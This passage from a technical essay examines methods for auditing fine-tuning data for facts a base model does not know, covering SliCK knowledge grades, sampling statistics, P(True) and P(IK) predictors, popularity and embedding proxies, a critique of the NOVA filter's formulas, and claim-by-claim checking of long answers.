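| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

One of the real questions was "What kind of work does Scott McGrew do?", with the reference answer "Journalist". The greedy answers included "Film director" and "Actor", and none was right. The sampled answers included "Musician" and the correct "Journalist", so the question was WeaklyKnown.

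Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes gives the right answer must have some association with the fact. But PaLM 2-S might sometimes answer "Journalist" for Scott McGrew even if it knew nothing about him, because journalism is a common occupation. If it did so 3% of the time, 160 independent samples would have a more than 99% chance of including that answer at least once. The WeaklyKnown category therefore mixes faint knowledge with lucky guesses.

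Guessing matters most when a question has few plausible answers. Kaplan and colleagues graded 8% of the questions about which country a place is in as Unknown for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, compared with 36% of the questions about capitals. The model may know more about countries, but they are also much easier to guess. An audit that counts one correct answer as knowledge will miss many unknown examples of this kind.

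### What zero correct answers proves

If the 160 samples were independent, a model that gives the right answer 2% of the time would have a 0.98^160, or about 4%, chance of missing every time. If it gives the right answer 1% of the time, that chance would be 20%. So even with independent samples, we can't tell from zero correct answers whether the model never produces a fact or produces it very rarely.

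The real samples aren't independent, because each group of 16 shares a prompt. For example, a model might give the right answer 20% of the time with one prompt in ten and never with the others, which still averages 2%. All 16 samples from a randomly chosen prompt would then miss with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8^16, or about 0.903. The chance that all 160 samples from ten prompts miss is 0.903^10, or about 36%, nine times the figure for independent samples.

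The low temperature also hides rare answers. At a temperature of 0.5, the model in effect squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that, at a temperature of 1, the right answer is a single token with a probability of 2%, one wrong answer has 50%, and 24 other wrong answers have 2% each. After squaring and rescaling, the right answer has a probability of only 0.15%, and there is a 78% chance that 160 independent samples would all miss it.

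"Unknown" means that the model rarely or never gives the reference answer under the prompts and settings used. The model may still hold knowledge that sampling never reveals.

Gekhman and colleagues checked the Unknown grade by testing the models after fine-tuning. Training hadn't covered the test facts, so if the grade was right, the tuned models should have kept failing on Unknown test questions. They did, scoring at most 3.2% on those questions with every training set the researchers used.

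Failing this check doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, only that this kind of fine-tuning doesn't bring it out. The same models also failed on most WeaklyKnown questions, where accuracy never rose above 17.2%, although the base model had produced the correct answer to each of them at least once.

A second study found a higher error rate for one model. Li, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradual Learning*, graded about 169,000 questions for Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B, trained each model only on its MaybeKnown examples, and graded the questions again. Of the facts that had been Unknown, 3.4% rose to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown in Qwen and 8.3% in Llama. Their standard was more lenient, since a fact could move up with one correct greedy answer in ten, and some of those answers were probably guesses. Still, 3.2% shouldn't be taken as a general error rate for SliCK.

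Using fewer prompts makes the grades less accurate. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten, the tuned models answered more of the supposedly Unknown questions correctly, so the set contained more false unknowns. We would expect this from the example with shared prompts. In that example, 160 prompts with one sample each would take about as much compute as ten prompts with 16 samples each, but would reduce the chance of missing the fact from 36% to 4%. An auditor with fixed compute should probably use more prompts and take fewer samples from each.

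Grades also change by chance. When Li and colleagues graded the same untrained model twice, about one question in ten changed grade, even though they had merged WeaklyKnown and Unknown into a single grade. MaybeKnown was the least stable grade, with 22% of its questions changing. No question moved between HighlyKnown and the merged bottom grade, so the errors are mostly between neighbouring grades.

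### Asking the model to judge its own knowledge

An auditor could also ask the model whether one answer is right, instead of sampling 170 answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, using Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The model answers a question, and is then asked in a second prompt, which repeats the question and the proposed answer, whether that answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers in general. On short-answer tasks, the judgements improved when the prompt also listed five sampled answers for comparison.

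Gekhman and colleagues adapted P(True) for auditing by asking the model whether the reference answer was correct, instead of asking about its own answer. They classed every question that scored below a threshold as unknown, and tried every threshold. When P(True) and SliCK flagged the same number of questions as unknown, the tuned model correctly answered far more of those flagged by P(True), so P(True) had wrongly classed more questions as unknown.

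They call this comparison preliminary, and it may be a little unfair to P(True) because their prompt contained no solved examples or alternative answers. Adding examples might not have changed much. Kadavath and colleagues found that examples mainly improve calibration, so that answers rated at 70% are right about 70% of the time, but a comparison across all thresholds depends only on how the scores rank the questions. Listing alternative answers might have improved the ranking, but the auditor would have to sample those answers first, which would reduce the saving.

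P(True) is also an easier test than recall. A model that has never encountered Scott McGrew could still rate "journalist" as a likely occupation, and the audit would then miss an unknown example.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer (IK stands for "I know"), from the question alone. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers at a temperature of 1. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The model learned to predict these labels through an extra output on the network. After training, it can score a question by reading it once, without writing an answer.

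They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer scores higher than one it can't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The 52-billion-parameter model trained on trivia questions reached 0.86 on new trivia questions. It did much worse on some other tasks, with 0.61 for predicting the last word of a passage and 0.69 for writing Python functions. Its scores on the last-word task were also so badly calibrated that always answering "50%" would have given a smaller average squared error. Training on trivia, arithmetic, last words and Python together raised the last-word AUROC to 0.85.

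An auditor could sample answers for part of a dataset, train a P(IK) predictor on them, and use it to score the rest, provided the two parts contain similar questions. The predictor might learn which questions are hard in general, but the auditor needs to know which are hard for this model. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability with different pre-training data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own knowledge than the other's, but the effect was small.

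### Which grades are worth keeping

If unknown examples do harm, a training set of only HighlyKnown examples might be the safest. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by training PaLM 2-S on sets of equal size, each drawn from a single grade, and on one set with the natural mixture of all four grades. The table gives accuracy on the full test set and on its MaybeKnown questions alone.

| Training set | Early stopping | After 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, early stopping |
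|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 60.1% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 59.2% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 52.9% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 67.6% |

Training on data from the strictest filter gave accuracy about three points lower than training on MaybeKnown examples, and also lower than training on unfiltered data. Nearly all of the three-point gap came from questions that the model only partly knew. On HighlyKnown test questions, the two training sets gave almost the same accuracy, 98.7% and 98.4%. Training on facts that the model recalls unreliably seems to make such facts easier to recall, including ones that weren't in the training set.

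With early stopping, the natural mixture did as well as MaybeKnown examples alone, so a training set may only need to contain some MaybeKnown examples. The natural mixture fell behind, by 1.4 points, only after long training.

WeaklyKnown examples are a borderline case. The model trained only on them got 95.0% of the HighlyKnown test questions right at early stopping, but 73.5% after 50 epochs. That is a serious loss, though smaller than the one from Unknown examples. A developer who stops early could probably keep WeaklyKnown examples, but one who trains for a long time should probably drop them.

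Training only on MaybeKnown examples isn't ideal either. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, it raised Qwen2-7B's test accuracy from 29.9% to 33.0% and Llama 3 8B's from 31.6% to 39.2%, but 9% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown to Qwen fell to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. The researchers then trained Qwen a second time on the facts that were now MaybeKnown, mixed with a fifth of the HighlyKnown ones, and its accuracy rose to 33.8%.

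A sensible cut-off would keep both HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown examples. This is an inference from the results of training on one grade at a time, since Gekhman and colleagues didn't train on a combination of just those two grades.

Dataset size also matters. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) describes fine-tuning five models on examples grouped into five levels by how well the model already knew the facts. Accuracy peaked at only 240 examples and often fell with more. At 1,920 examples, results depended strongly on how well the model had known the training facts. If a few hundred examples are enough to teach a question format, a developer can discard many doubtful ones.

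### When a right answer counts as wrong

A program grades each answer by checking whether it means the same thing as the reference answer. Exact matching almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects some right ones. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed the match. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the reference, and four were at a different level of detail (two broader and two narrower).

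A model that calls something by a different name from the reference answer will tend to use that name every time, so the same grading error can recur in all 170 answers. One error in ten would hardly matter if the errors were random, because a fact is Unknown only if every answer fails. Answers at a different level of detail from the reference can also fail every time. SliCK graded the question "Where is Benedict located?" Unknown, with the reference answer "Hubbard County", which is in Minnesota. PaLM 2-S answered with the wrong states, such as Louisiana and Texas, but the grade would have been the same if it had answered "Minnesota" 170 times.

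Questions with several right answers are another source of false unknowns. Gekhman and colleagues removed such questions from the dataset, while Li and colleagues accepted only the first answer listed in their test set.

Matching names across languages is harder still. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in both Arabic and English. In a pilot with 200 facts, the model appeared to know only 6 when they compared its English answers with references written in Arabic, and 30 once they added alternative names to the references. In the full study, even with the alternative names, their matching program disagreed with a language model judge on between 4.6% and 13.4% of answers, mostly by rejecting answers that the judge accepted.

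A looser rule accepts any answer that contains the reference answer. Li and colleagues used it because models often add extra words. But one of their questions was "Who performed Rodney Crowell - Greatest Hits?", with the reference answer "Rodney Crowell", so a model could pass by repeating the question. Aijaz and colleagues prevented this by never accepting a reference answer that appears in the question, but under that rule even a correct answer to such a question is marked wrong.

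A reasonable compromise for an audit would be to run the low-compute match on every question, then have a person or a strong model read the most common answers to each flagged question. This would catch repeated synonyms and differences in detail before the developer deletes anything.

### The cost of sampling, and how to reduce it

SliCK needs 170 inference steps per example, and Gekhman and colleagues ran more than 15 million steps to grade their whole dataset. Sampling on this scale is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. Aijaz and colleagues estimate that sampling about 12.7 million answers from Gemma-4-12B, a mid-sized open model, takes about 39 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. Larger models take longer, as do models that reason at length before they answer.

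The simplest way to reduce computation is to skip the sampled answers and use only the ten greedy ones, which cuts the number of answers by a factor of 17. This still separates HighlyKnown from MaybeKnown, but it merges WeaklyKnown with Unknown. Li and colleagues did this when they regraded their models, because they wanted to train only on the top two grades. Merging the bottom two grades does little harm if the developer plans to delete both anyway, but it is riskier if the developer plans to replace flagged answers with "I don't know". For PaLM 2-S, a third of the examples in the merged grade were WeaklyKnown, and replacing some of their answers would create a reverse mismatch.

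Aijaz and colleagues tested a method that takes even less compute, sampling a single answer. They graded facts more simply than SliCK does, using eight answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and counted a fact as unknown if fewer than a quarter of the answers were right. When a single answer was wrong, the fact was also unknown by the eight-sample test between 91% and 97% of the time. Distinguishing weak from firm knowledge took at least four samples.

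Those figures depend heavily on the dataset. The facts were obscure, and the models didn't know 67% to 93% of them in either language. An alignment dataset may contain a much smaller share of unknown facts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 facts are unknown and the model always gets them wrong, while it answers each of the other 800 correctly 90% of the time. Sampling one answer per fact would flag 280 facts as unknown, but only 200 of them (71%) would be.

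In such a dataset, one answer works better as a first pass. The auditor would accept the 720 facts that the model got right and run the full SliCK test on the other 280. That takes about 48,000 answers instead of 170,000, although the auditor would also accept a few lucky guesses. Aijaz and colleagues instead take the extra samples for facts that seem to be known, which makes sense when nearly all the facts are unknown.

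An auditor can also test knowledge without generating answers. Aijaz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden state (the vector that represents the text read so far) at the end of each question. It separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. But they trained and tested it only on clear cases, leaving out weakly known facts and any unknown fact that the model had answered correctly even once. The classifier would probably do worse on a real dataset, which is full of such cases.

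### Popularity as a substitute

An auditor can also estimate what a model knows without running it, because models tend to know more about subjects that appear in many texts. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) split question sets in half by subject popularity, measured by Wikipedia page count, and fine-tuned Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on each half.

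In their most careful test, the popular and unpopular halves of the training data used the same three answers: "USA" for a country, "Soccer" for a sport and "Actor" for an occupation. The popular half included the actor Vanessa Angel, with a page count of 157,667, and the unpopular half included Edwin Wallock, with 68. All the test questions had other answers, so repeating the training answers couldn't help. The model trained on popular subjects got 44.5% right, and the one trained on unpopular subjects got 37.4%. The two models did equally well on the most popular test subjects. The gap appeared on the less popular ones, which is surprising because those were more like the unpopular training set.

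On ordinary question sets, models trained on the popular half of the data scored 4 to 7 points higher than models trained on the unpopular half, and they matched or beat models trained on all of it. Models trained on a random half did only slightly worse than those trained on the popular half, so a moderate number of well-known examples seems to prevent most of the damage.

Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model. They define the salience of a fact as

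S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

where s is the subject, r the relation and a the answer, φ turns each into a vector, and W_V is the matrix in which the model stores associations. Salience measures how strongly the subject alone points to the answer. The model can also take a shortcut and guess from the wording of the question, since "actor" is a fair guess for any question about an occupation. When training presents a fact with low salience, the shortcut predicts the answer better than the subject does, so the model shifts its attention from the subject to the wording. The same wording appears in every question of that type, so the shift affects all of them. A fact with high salience pushes attention back towards the subject.

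This is the loss of attention to names that Dang and colleagues later measured after training on unknown facts. But Ghosal and colleagues found the effect in a simulation where pre-training had covered every fact and the model could recall them all in their original form. Training on weakly stored facts can therefore do harm, as training on missing facts can, which fits the poor results from WeaklyKnown examples. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a fact's salience grows at least in proportion to how often the fact appears in pre-training, which is the theoretical case for using popularity as a substitute.

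This probably doesn't conflict with the finding that HighlyKnown examples aren't the best training set, because the popular half of a dataset is a much looser selection than HighlyKnown and would normally include many partly known facts.

Popularity is a crude way to judge individual examples. It applies to the subject rather than the fact, so an obscure detail about a famous person would count as known. It also gives the same result for every model. In Aijaz and colleagues' data, popularity alone separated known from unknown facts with an AUROC of at most 0.60, barely better than chance. Arabic Wikipedia is a hard case because even its most popular subjects were mostly unknown to the models, so popularity may work better on a broader range of subjects. It seems good enough for choosing a better half of a large dataset, but not for deciding which examples to relabel.

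### Predicting knowledge from embeddings

A more flexible substitute uses an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a vector that reflects its meaning. In *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked a language model about a sample of facts and trained a linear layer to predict its responses from the embeddings of those facts. The layer could then score other facts without querying the language model again.

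The best embedding model correctly predicted 91% of GPT-4o-mini's responses on facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Always predicting the more common response would have scored 67%. The method did less well on open models. For Llama 3.1 8B, one embedding model reached an AUROC of 0.81, but the other six scored between 0.51 and 0.67. On a second database, the best result for that model was 0.69, and for Llama 3.3 70B every embedding model failed.

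These tests used yes-or-no judgements about whether a statement was true, so the method learned to predict recognition rather than recall. An auditor could instead train the same kind of predictor on SliCK grades, but it would also learn any errors in those grades. Sharma and colleagues' method gave uneven results, so it is better suited to choosing which examples to sample first than to replacing sampling.

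## Comparing sampled answers with a long demonstration

An audit of long demonstrations has to compare meanings, because exact matching stops working once an answer is more than a few words long. Ten sampled explanations of the difference between HTML and CSS may all be correct and have hardly a sentence in common. None will match the demonstration word for word, so SliCK would grade the example Unknown even if all ten were correct. The looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, fails too, because no sample will contain the whole demonstration.

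*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter called NOVA, which samples ten answers to each instruction from the base model at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt starts with a few solved examples that show the model how to respond. A spread score measures how much the ten answers differ from one another, and a match score measures how many of them mean the same as the demonstration.

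### How far the answers spread

A model's sampled answers to a question should vary more when it is guessing than when it knows the answer. *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to detect hallucinations. It compared the hidden states of the sampled answers instead of the words, so that two wordings of the same answer count as close. Its detector beat one based on word overlap by up to 8.9 points of AUROC on a reading-comprehension test. On trivia questions with answers of one or two words, the model's average confidence in its tokens worked best, so hidden states seem to help mainly with longer answers.

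NOVA takes the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each answer. This gives K vectors e_1 to e_K (K = 10) with mean μ, and their covariance matrix is

C = 1/(K − 1) · Σ_i (e_i − μ)(e_i − μ)ᵀ

The eigenvalues of C, written λ_i, are the variances of this cloud of points along its own axes. If the vectors came from a Gaussian distribution, their differential entropy, which grows with the volume of the cloud, would be

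F_ins = ½ log det C + (d/2)(log 2π + 1) = ½ Σ_i log λ_i + G

Here d is the number of dimensions and G is a constant that depends only on d. High entropy means scattered answers, which NOVA treats as a sign that the instruction is unfamiliar.

The paper prints the last step as ½ Σ_i λ_i + G, without the logarithms. The slip is still there in the version that Si and colleagues published at the 2025 ACL conference, while the corresponding formula in *INSIDE* has the logarithms. The printed formula isn't meaningless, since the eigenvalues add up to the total variance, a reasonable measure of spread. But the two versions behave differently, as an invented case with only two dimensions shows:

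| Sampled answers | Eigenvalues | Entropy (with logarithms) | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 4 and 1 | 3.53 | 5.34 |
| Close together | 0.04 and 0.01 | −1.07 | 2.86 |

Si and colleagues write that F_ins approaches G when the model is familiar with the instruction. The printed formula does this, but the real entropy falls without limit as the answers converge.

The number of samples causes a second problem. Hidden states in Llama 3 8B have 4,096 dimensions, but ten sampled answers can vary in at most nine directions. At least 4,087 eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are therefore zero, so its determinant is zero and the entropy is minus infinity for every instruction, however much the answers differ. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using a ten-by-ten matrix that compares the answers with one another, and by adding a small constant (0.001) to its diagonal. *OpenHalDet*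 (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, adds the same constant in its version of their score. Neither the main text nor the appendix of the NOVA paper mentions such a correction.

### How many answers match the demonstration

The spread score would be the same whatever the demonstration said. For the match score, NOVA uses a natural language inference model, a small classifier that predicts whether one text logically implies another. Two answers count as equivalent if each implies the other, and equivalent answers form a group. The classifier then compares the demonstration with each sampled answer in the same way. NOVA calculates what fraction of each group matches the demonstration, and assigns the demonstration to the group with the highest fraction. The match score is that group's share of all the samples:

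F_res = (answers in the chosen group) / K

Suppose an instruction asks why a minor poet left Vienna, and the demonstration explains that she had tuberculosis and needed mountain air. The base model's ten answers might fall into three groups:

| Reason given | Answers in the group | Answers that match the demonstration | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exile for her politics | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Illness | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
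| Debts | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The demonstration joins the illness group, which holds three of the ten answers, so F_res is 0.3. The third illness answer counts even though the classifier didn't match it with the demonstration directly.

Counting the whole group makes the score tolerant of such misses, but it also magnifies mistakes. If the classifier had matched the demonstration with only one answer, from the exile group, that group would have won with a fraction of one sixth, and F_res would have been 0.6. If the demonstration matches no answer, every fraction is zero and no group wins. Many programming libraries break such a tie by returning the first group, which would again give 0.6 here. Si and colleagues write that the score should be close to 0 in this case, so an implementation needs a separate rule for it.

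Requiring a demonstration and a sampled answer to imply each other is a strict test for long texts. If a demonstration about HTML and CSS mentions that CSS stands for "Cascading Style Sheets" and a sampled answer leaves this out, the demonstration may imply the sample, but the sample can't imply the demonstration. Each extra detail makes a match less likely, so a long demonstration could score 0 even if the model knows every fact in it. A single unknown date in an otherwise familiar answer could also lead to a 0, and the score wouldn't show which sentence caused it. Checking each claim separately avoids these problems.

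### From two scores to a training set

NOVA divides one score by the other:

F_familiarity = F_res / F_ins

A high match score and a low spread should give a high result, but this works only if the divisor, F_ins, is positive. In the two-dimensional example, a demonstration that matches all of the closely grouped answers would score 1 / −1.07, or −0.93. One that matches a tenth of the scattered answers would score 0.1 / 3.53, or 0.03, so it would wrongly rank as more familiar.

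If a developer restored the logarithms and added 0.001 to the diagonal of the full matrix for Llama 3 8B, F_ins would be negative for practically every instruction, because the 4,087 empty directions would contribute about −14,100 to it, while G is only about 5,800. The demonstrations that matched no samples would rank highest. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because they only rank answers by their score and never divide by it.

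Si and colleagues' examples are in a sensible order. In the most familiar demonstration in Alpaca, the instruction is to give the opposite of "assured" and the answer is "Doubtful". The code they ran therefore probably did not use the corrected formula. It may have used the printed one, which is always positive. In that case G would dominate unless the total variance was in the thousands, and the spread score would mostly break ties between demonstrations with equal match scores. Such ties are common, because with ten samples F_res can take only eleven values. Anyone rebuilding NOVA could avoid the problem by ranking the demonstrations separately on spread and match and averaging the two ranks.

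NOVA already uses averaged ranks for its last step, which brings in quality. Si and colleagues found in early tests that choosing by familiarity alone made models worse at following instructions. They therefore trained a small model to score quality, using 3,751 Alpaca demonstrations that language experts had revised. The amount of editing served as the measure of quality. Each demonstration then gets a final rank:

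R_final = ½ (R_familiarity + R_quality)

A demonstration that ranks 1,000th for familiarity and 9,000th for quality ties with one that ranks 5,000th for both. High quality can therefore make up for a good deal of unfamiliarity. If the two ranks were unrelated, the best 5% overall would include some demonstrations from as far as 32% of the way down the familiarity ranking.

With NOVA, the developer keeps the top 5, 10 or 15% of demonstrations and discards the rest. Keeping 5% of Alpaca's 52,002 demonstrations leaves 2,600. This method selects a small training set but doesn't identify which demonstrations are unknown to the model. A developer keeping the top 5% would discard the other 95% even if the model knew everything in the dataset. An auditor who wants to flag unknown examples would have to add a cut-off for what counts as unknown.

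Scoring all of Alpaca takes about 520,000 sampled answers. That is about 10 per example, far fewer than SliCK's 170, although each answer is much longer. Comparing every pair of texts in both directions takes 110 classifier predictions per demonstration, which requires little compute because the classifier has only 0.3 billion parameters.

### What the filter achieved

The main tests used Llama 3 8B and two datasets, Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT4. The answers in Alpaca-GPT4 come from GPT-4, a stronger model. To measure factual accuracy, Si and colleagues had each tuned model write 500 short biographies. They used GPT-3.5 to split these into atomic claims (single checkable statements) and check each claim against a reference source. FactScore is the percentage of claims that the source supports. To measure instruction following, they had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench,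 which cover writing, roleplay, reasoning, coding and other tasks.

This table shows the results for Alpaca-GPT4. Every filtered set contains 5% of the data.

| Training set | FactScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| NOVA | 50.5 | 64.6 |
| NOVA without the spread score | 47.6 | 64.1 |
| NOVA without the match score | 48.3 | 63.8 |
| Familiarity only, no quality score | 55.6 | 48.6 |
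| Quality only, no familiarity | 43.7 | 65.2 |

NOVA raised FactScore by 8.6 points and barely changed MT-Bench. The FactScore gain on the original Alpaca was similar, from 42.4 to 50.3. With the much larger Llama 3 70B, the score rose from 53.7 to 60.9 on Alpaca-GPT4. Keeping more data reduced the benefit for Llama 3 8B, which scored 48.1 with 10% of Alpaca-GPT4 and 46.9 with 15%.

The NOVA model scored higher even though it made slightly more claims, averaging 33.8 per biography compared with 32.0 for the model trained on all the data. Both models wrote a biography every time, so the NOVA model hadn't learned to abstain. Multiplying the average number of claims by the average share supported gives roughly 17 supported and 17 unsupported claims per biography for the NOVA model, compared with 13 and 19 for the other model.

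The most informative comparison in the table is between NOVA and quality alone. Both training sets were the same size and used the same quality score, so the 6.8-point difference must come from choosing by familiarity or from chance. Chance remains possible because Si and colleagues report only one result for each condition. Each of the two familiarity scores also seems to help, though the differences of 2 to 3 points are less certain.

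This doesn't prove that the missing 95% did harm because it contained unknown facts. NOVA's familiarity measure also favours short answers and tasks with only one good solution. Training on such demonstrations might make a model write biographies more carefully for reasons largely unrelated to what the base model knew. Results on FollowRAG, where the models answered questions with retrieved passages in the prompt, are some evidence for this. Missing knowledge should matter much less there, yet NOVA raised the score from 38.1 to 45.3, nearly as large a gain as for biographies.

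The experiments also lack a control trained on a random 5% of the data. The full dataset gave the model about 9,750 training updates and the reduced one only about 490, and Gekhman and colleagues had found that unknown examples do most of their harm late in training. Any small subset might therefore have helped. Three other filters, none designed to measure knowledge, reached FactScores of 46.7 to 47.2 with 5% of the data, achieving more than half of NOVA's gain. One chooses demonstrations by difficulty, another by quality and diversity, and the third, Nuggets, favours those that work well as a solved example in a prompt. The Nuggets model also wrote longer biographies than the NOVA model, averaging 42.3 claims. It made more supported claims per biography (about 20), but also more unsupported ones (about 22).

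However, choosing by quality alone also cut the data to 5% and gained only 1.8 points, so reducing the data doesn't guarantee a large improvement. This filter is still a poor substitute for a random sample, because high-quality demonstrations may contain more expert detail that the model doesn't know, as Si and colleagues suspect. A random 5% could score between 43.7 and the other filters' 47, or outside that range. Without that result, we can't say how much of the 8.6 points an auditor should credit to measuring familiarity.

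NOVA's FactScore stayed between 48.9 and 50.5 at sampling temperatures from 0.2 to 1.3, but fell to 43.6 at a temperature of 0, almost the same as with quality alone. At 0, all ten samples are identical, so the spread score can't distinguish between instructions. The match score wouldn't help under the printed voting rule, because the only group always wins and every demonstration would score 1.

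Replacing the hidden states with vectors from a separate embedding model gave a FactScore of 49.8, so an auditor without access to hidden states may lose little. Measuring spread by word overlap gave 47.9, hardly better than using no spread score. Changing the classifier made little difference, and even GPT-4o judging equivalence gave 50.0. But when Si and colleagues dropped the grouping and voted directly on the text of the answers, the score was 47.3, lower than without any match score.

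### Agreement and knowledge

Consistent answers are evidence that a model has settled on an answer, but that answer may be wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base gave the same wrong figure ten times for the dark matter question, so the spread score would rate the question as highly familiar to it. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls such cases self-consistent errors and finds that they stay as common or become more common in larger models, while inconsistent errors become much rarer. If so, a measure of spread will miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. All four types of detector tested in the paper had serious trouble with self-consistent errors.

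An audit has an advantage over those detectors, because it has the demonstration to compare with. The two scores give different results in four typical cases:

| Case | Spread of samples | Match with the demonstration | What the model knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter, same wrong figure each time | Low | None | Not the stated fact |
| A poet's death, a different year each time | High | Little or none | Not the stated fact |
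| A false belief that the demonstration repeats | Low | High | Nothing true, but no mismatch |
| A list of party songs | High | None | Possibly everything in it |

In the first case, if an implementation correctly gives a match score of 0 to a demonstration that matches no samples, F_familiarity is also 0, however consistent the samples are. The gap in the voting rule is serious because ten answers that agree on the wrong figure form a single group, and a program that picks the first group in a tie would give the dark matter demonstration a perfect match score of 1. Combined with the low spread, that score would make it one of the most familiar examples in the dataset.

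A consistent error can also go undetected if the classifier misses small differences. For example, it might label two paragraphs on dark matter as equivalent when they differ only in one percentage. An auditor could test for this by changing a single fact in some demonstrations and checking that the match score falls.

### Why open-ended tasks look unfamiliar

The last case in the table is a real example from Alpaca, the demonstration that NOVA ranked as the least familiar in the dataset. The prompt asks for five songs for a summer night's party, and the answer lists songs such as "Shape of You" by Ed Sheeran and "Bad Guy" by Billie Eilish. A model could know every song on the list and still pick five others each time, because the request allows thousands of different lists. The ten samples would be widely scattered and none would imply the demonstration, so both scores would wrongly indicate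 ignorance.

The same applies to poems, stories, slogans and most advice. Once the quality score was included, the lowest-ranked demonstration was one on how to impress a customer, which recommends listening carefully and following up on commitments. It is hard to find a fact there that a base model might lack. This example looks like a false unknown, although Si and colleagues suggest that detailed answers to open-ended instructions may introduce knowledge that promotes hallucination. NOVA's familiarity score partly measures how tightly an instruction constrains the answer. The top-ranked demonstration converts a small Python dictionary to JSON, a task with essentially one right answer that requires no facts about the world beyond the two formats.

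This could explain why selection by familiarity alone lowered the MT-Bench score from 64.3 to 48.6. A training set without open-ended demonstrations gives a model little practice in writing or roleplay, which MT-Bench tests. Adding the quality score restored the average, presumably by bringing back some of those demonstrations. Si and colleagues report only the overall score, not the scores by task type that would test this explanation.

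An auditor can reduce the problem by ranking demonstrations only against others of the same type, such as song lists against other song lists. For tasks that call for invention, the auditor could skip the consistency check and separately check any facts in the demonstrations. For a song list, this would mean asking the model whether Billie Eilish recorded "Bad Guy" and ignoring whether it would have listed the song.

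## Checking a long answer claim by claim

Suppose a demonstration makes ten factual claims and the base model knows nine of them. With a single score for the whole answer, such as NOVA's consistency score, the developer can only keep or delete the entire answer. Keeping it trains the model to state a fact it doesn't know, and deleting it discards nine facts that were safe to use.

Long demonstrations often mix claims that are within the base model's knowledge with claims that are outside it. The demonstrations that Becker and colleagues audited each made about 11 claims that required knowledge, and 79% of these claims were within Qwen3-4B-Base's knowledge. If the unknown claims were spread at random, only about 7% of the demonstrations would be free of them. In practice they probably cluster in answers about obscure subjects, which would leave more answers clean, but a filter that rejected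 every demonstration with an unknown claim would still discard much of the dataset. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that most single tokens carry no meaning alone, which makes them too small a unit to check. Atomic claims are larger than single tokens and smaller than whole answers.

### From prompt to rewritten answer

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, audited instruction data in five steps, each of which can add errors. They picked out the prompts that ask for information, split each answer into atomic claims, scored the claims, removed or marked the doubtful ones, and merged the rest into a new answer.

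To select prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o give each one a main tag and any others that applied. They altered a demonstration only if its sole tag was "information seeking". In LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen demonstrations, 171 met this condition. The rule avoids pointless checks of poems and code, but it also excludes prompts that ask for both facts and advice.

A language model then splits each answer into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) warns that this step can add information the answer never stated or omit claims it made, and that the same text's FactScore can change with the splitter. Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, compared their splitter with an older one. The two sets of claims overlapped heavily in wording, but only 40% to 49% of the claims were identical.

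The effect of an omitted claim depends on how the developer builds the new answer. Wu and colleagues assembled it from the list of surviving claims, so an omitted claim disappears even if the model knew it. Becker and colleagues instead deleted unknown content from the original answer, so an omitted claim stays in unchecked.

Splitting also strips away context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives the example of a John Smith who supports government regulation in one field and opposes it in others, such as healthcare. Without the field, a true claim about his support can look false. But if every claim has its context put back, several claims may repeat the same fact, which *DnDScore* (2024) found can inflate a factuality score. *Molecular Facts* (2024) also cautions that a claim that still contains several facts can fail because of a minor one. That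 happened to the claim about Warsaw, where the model usually knew the year but sometimes named the wrong city.

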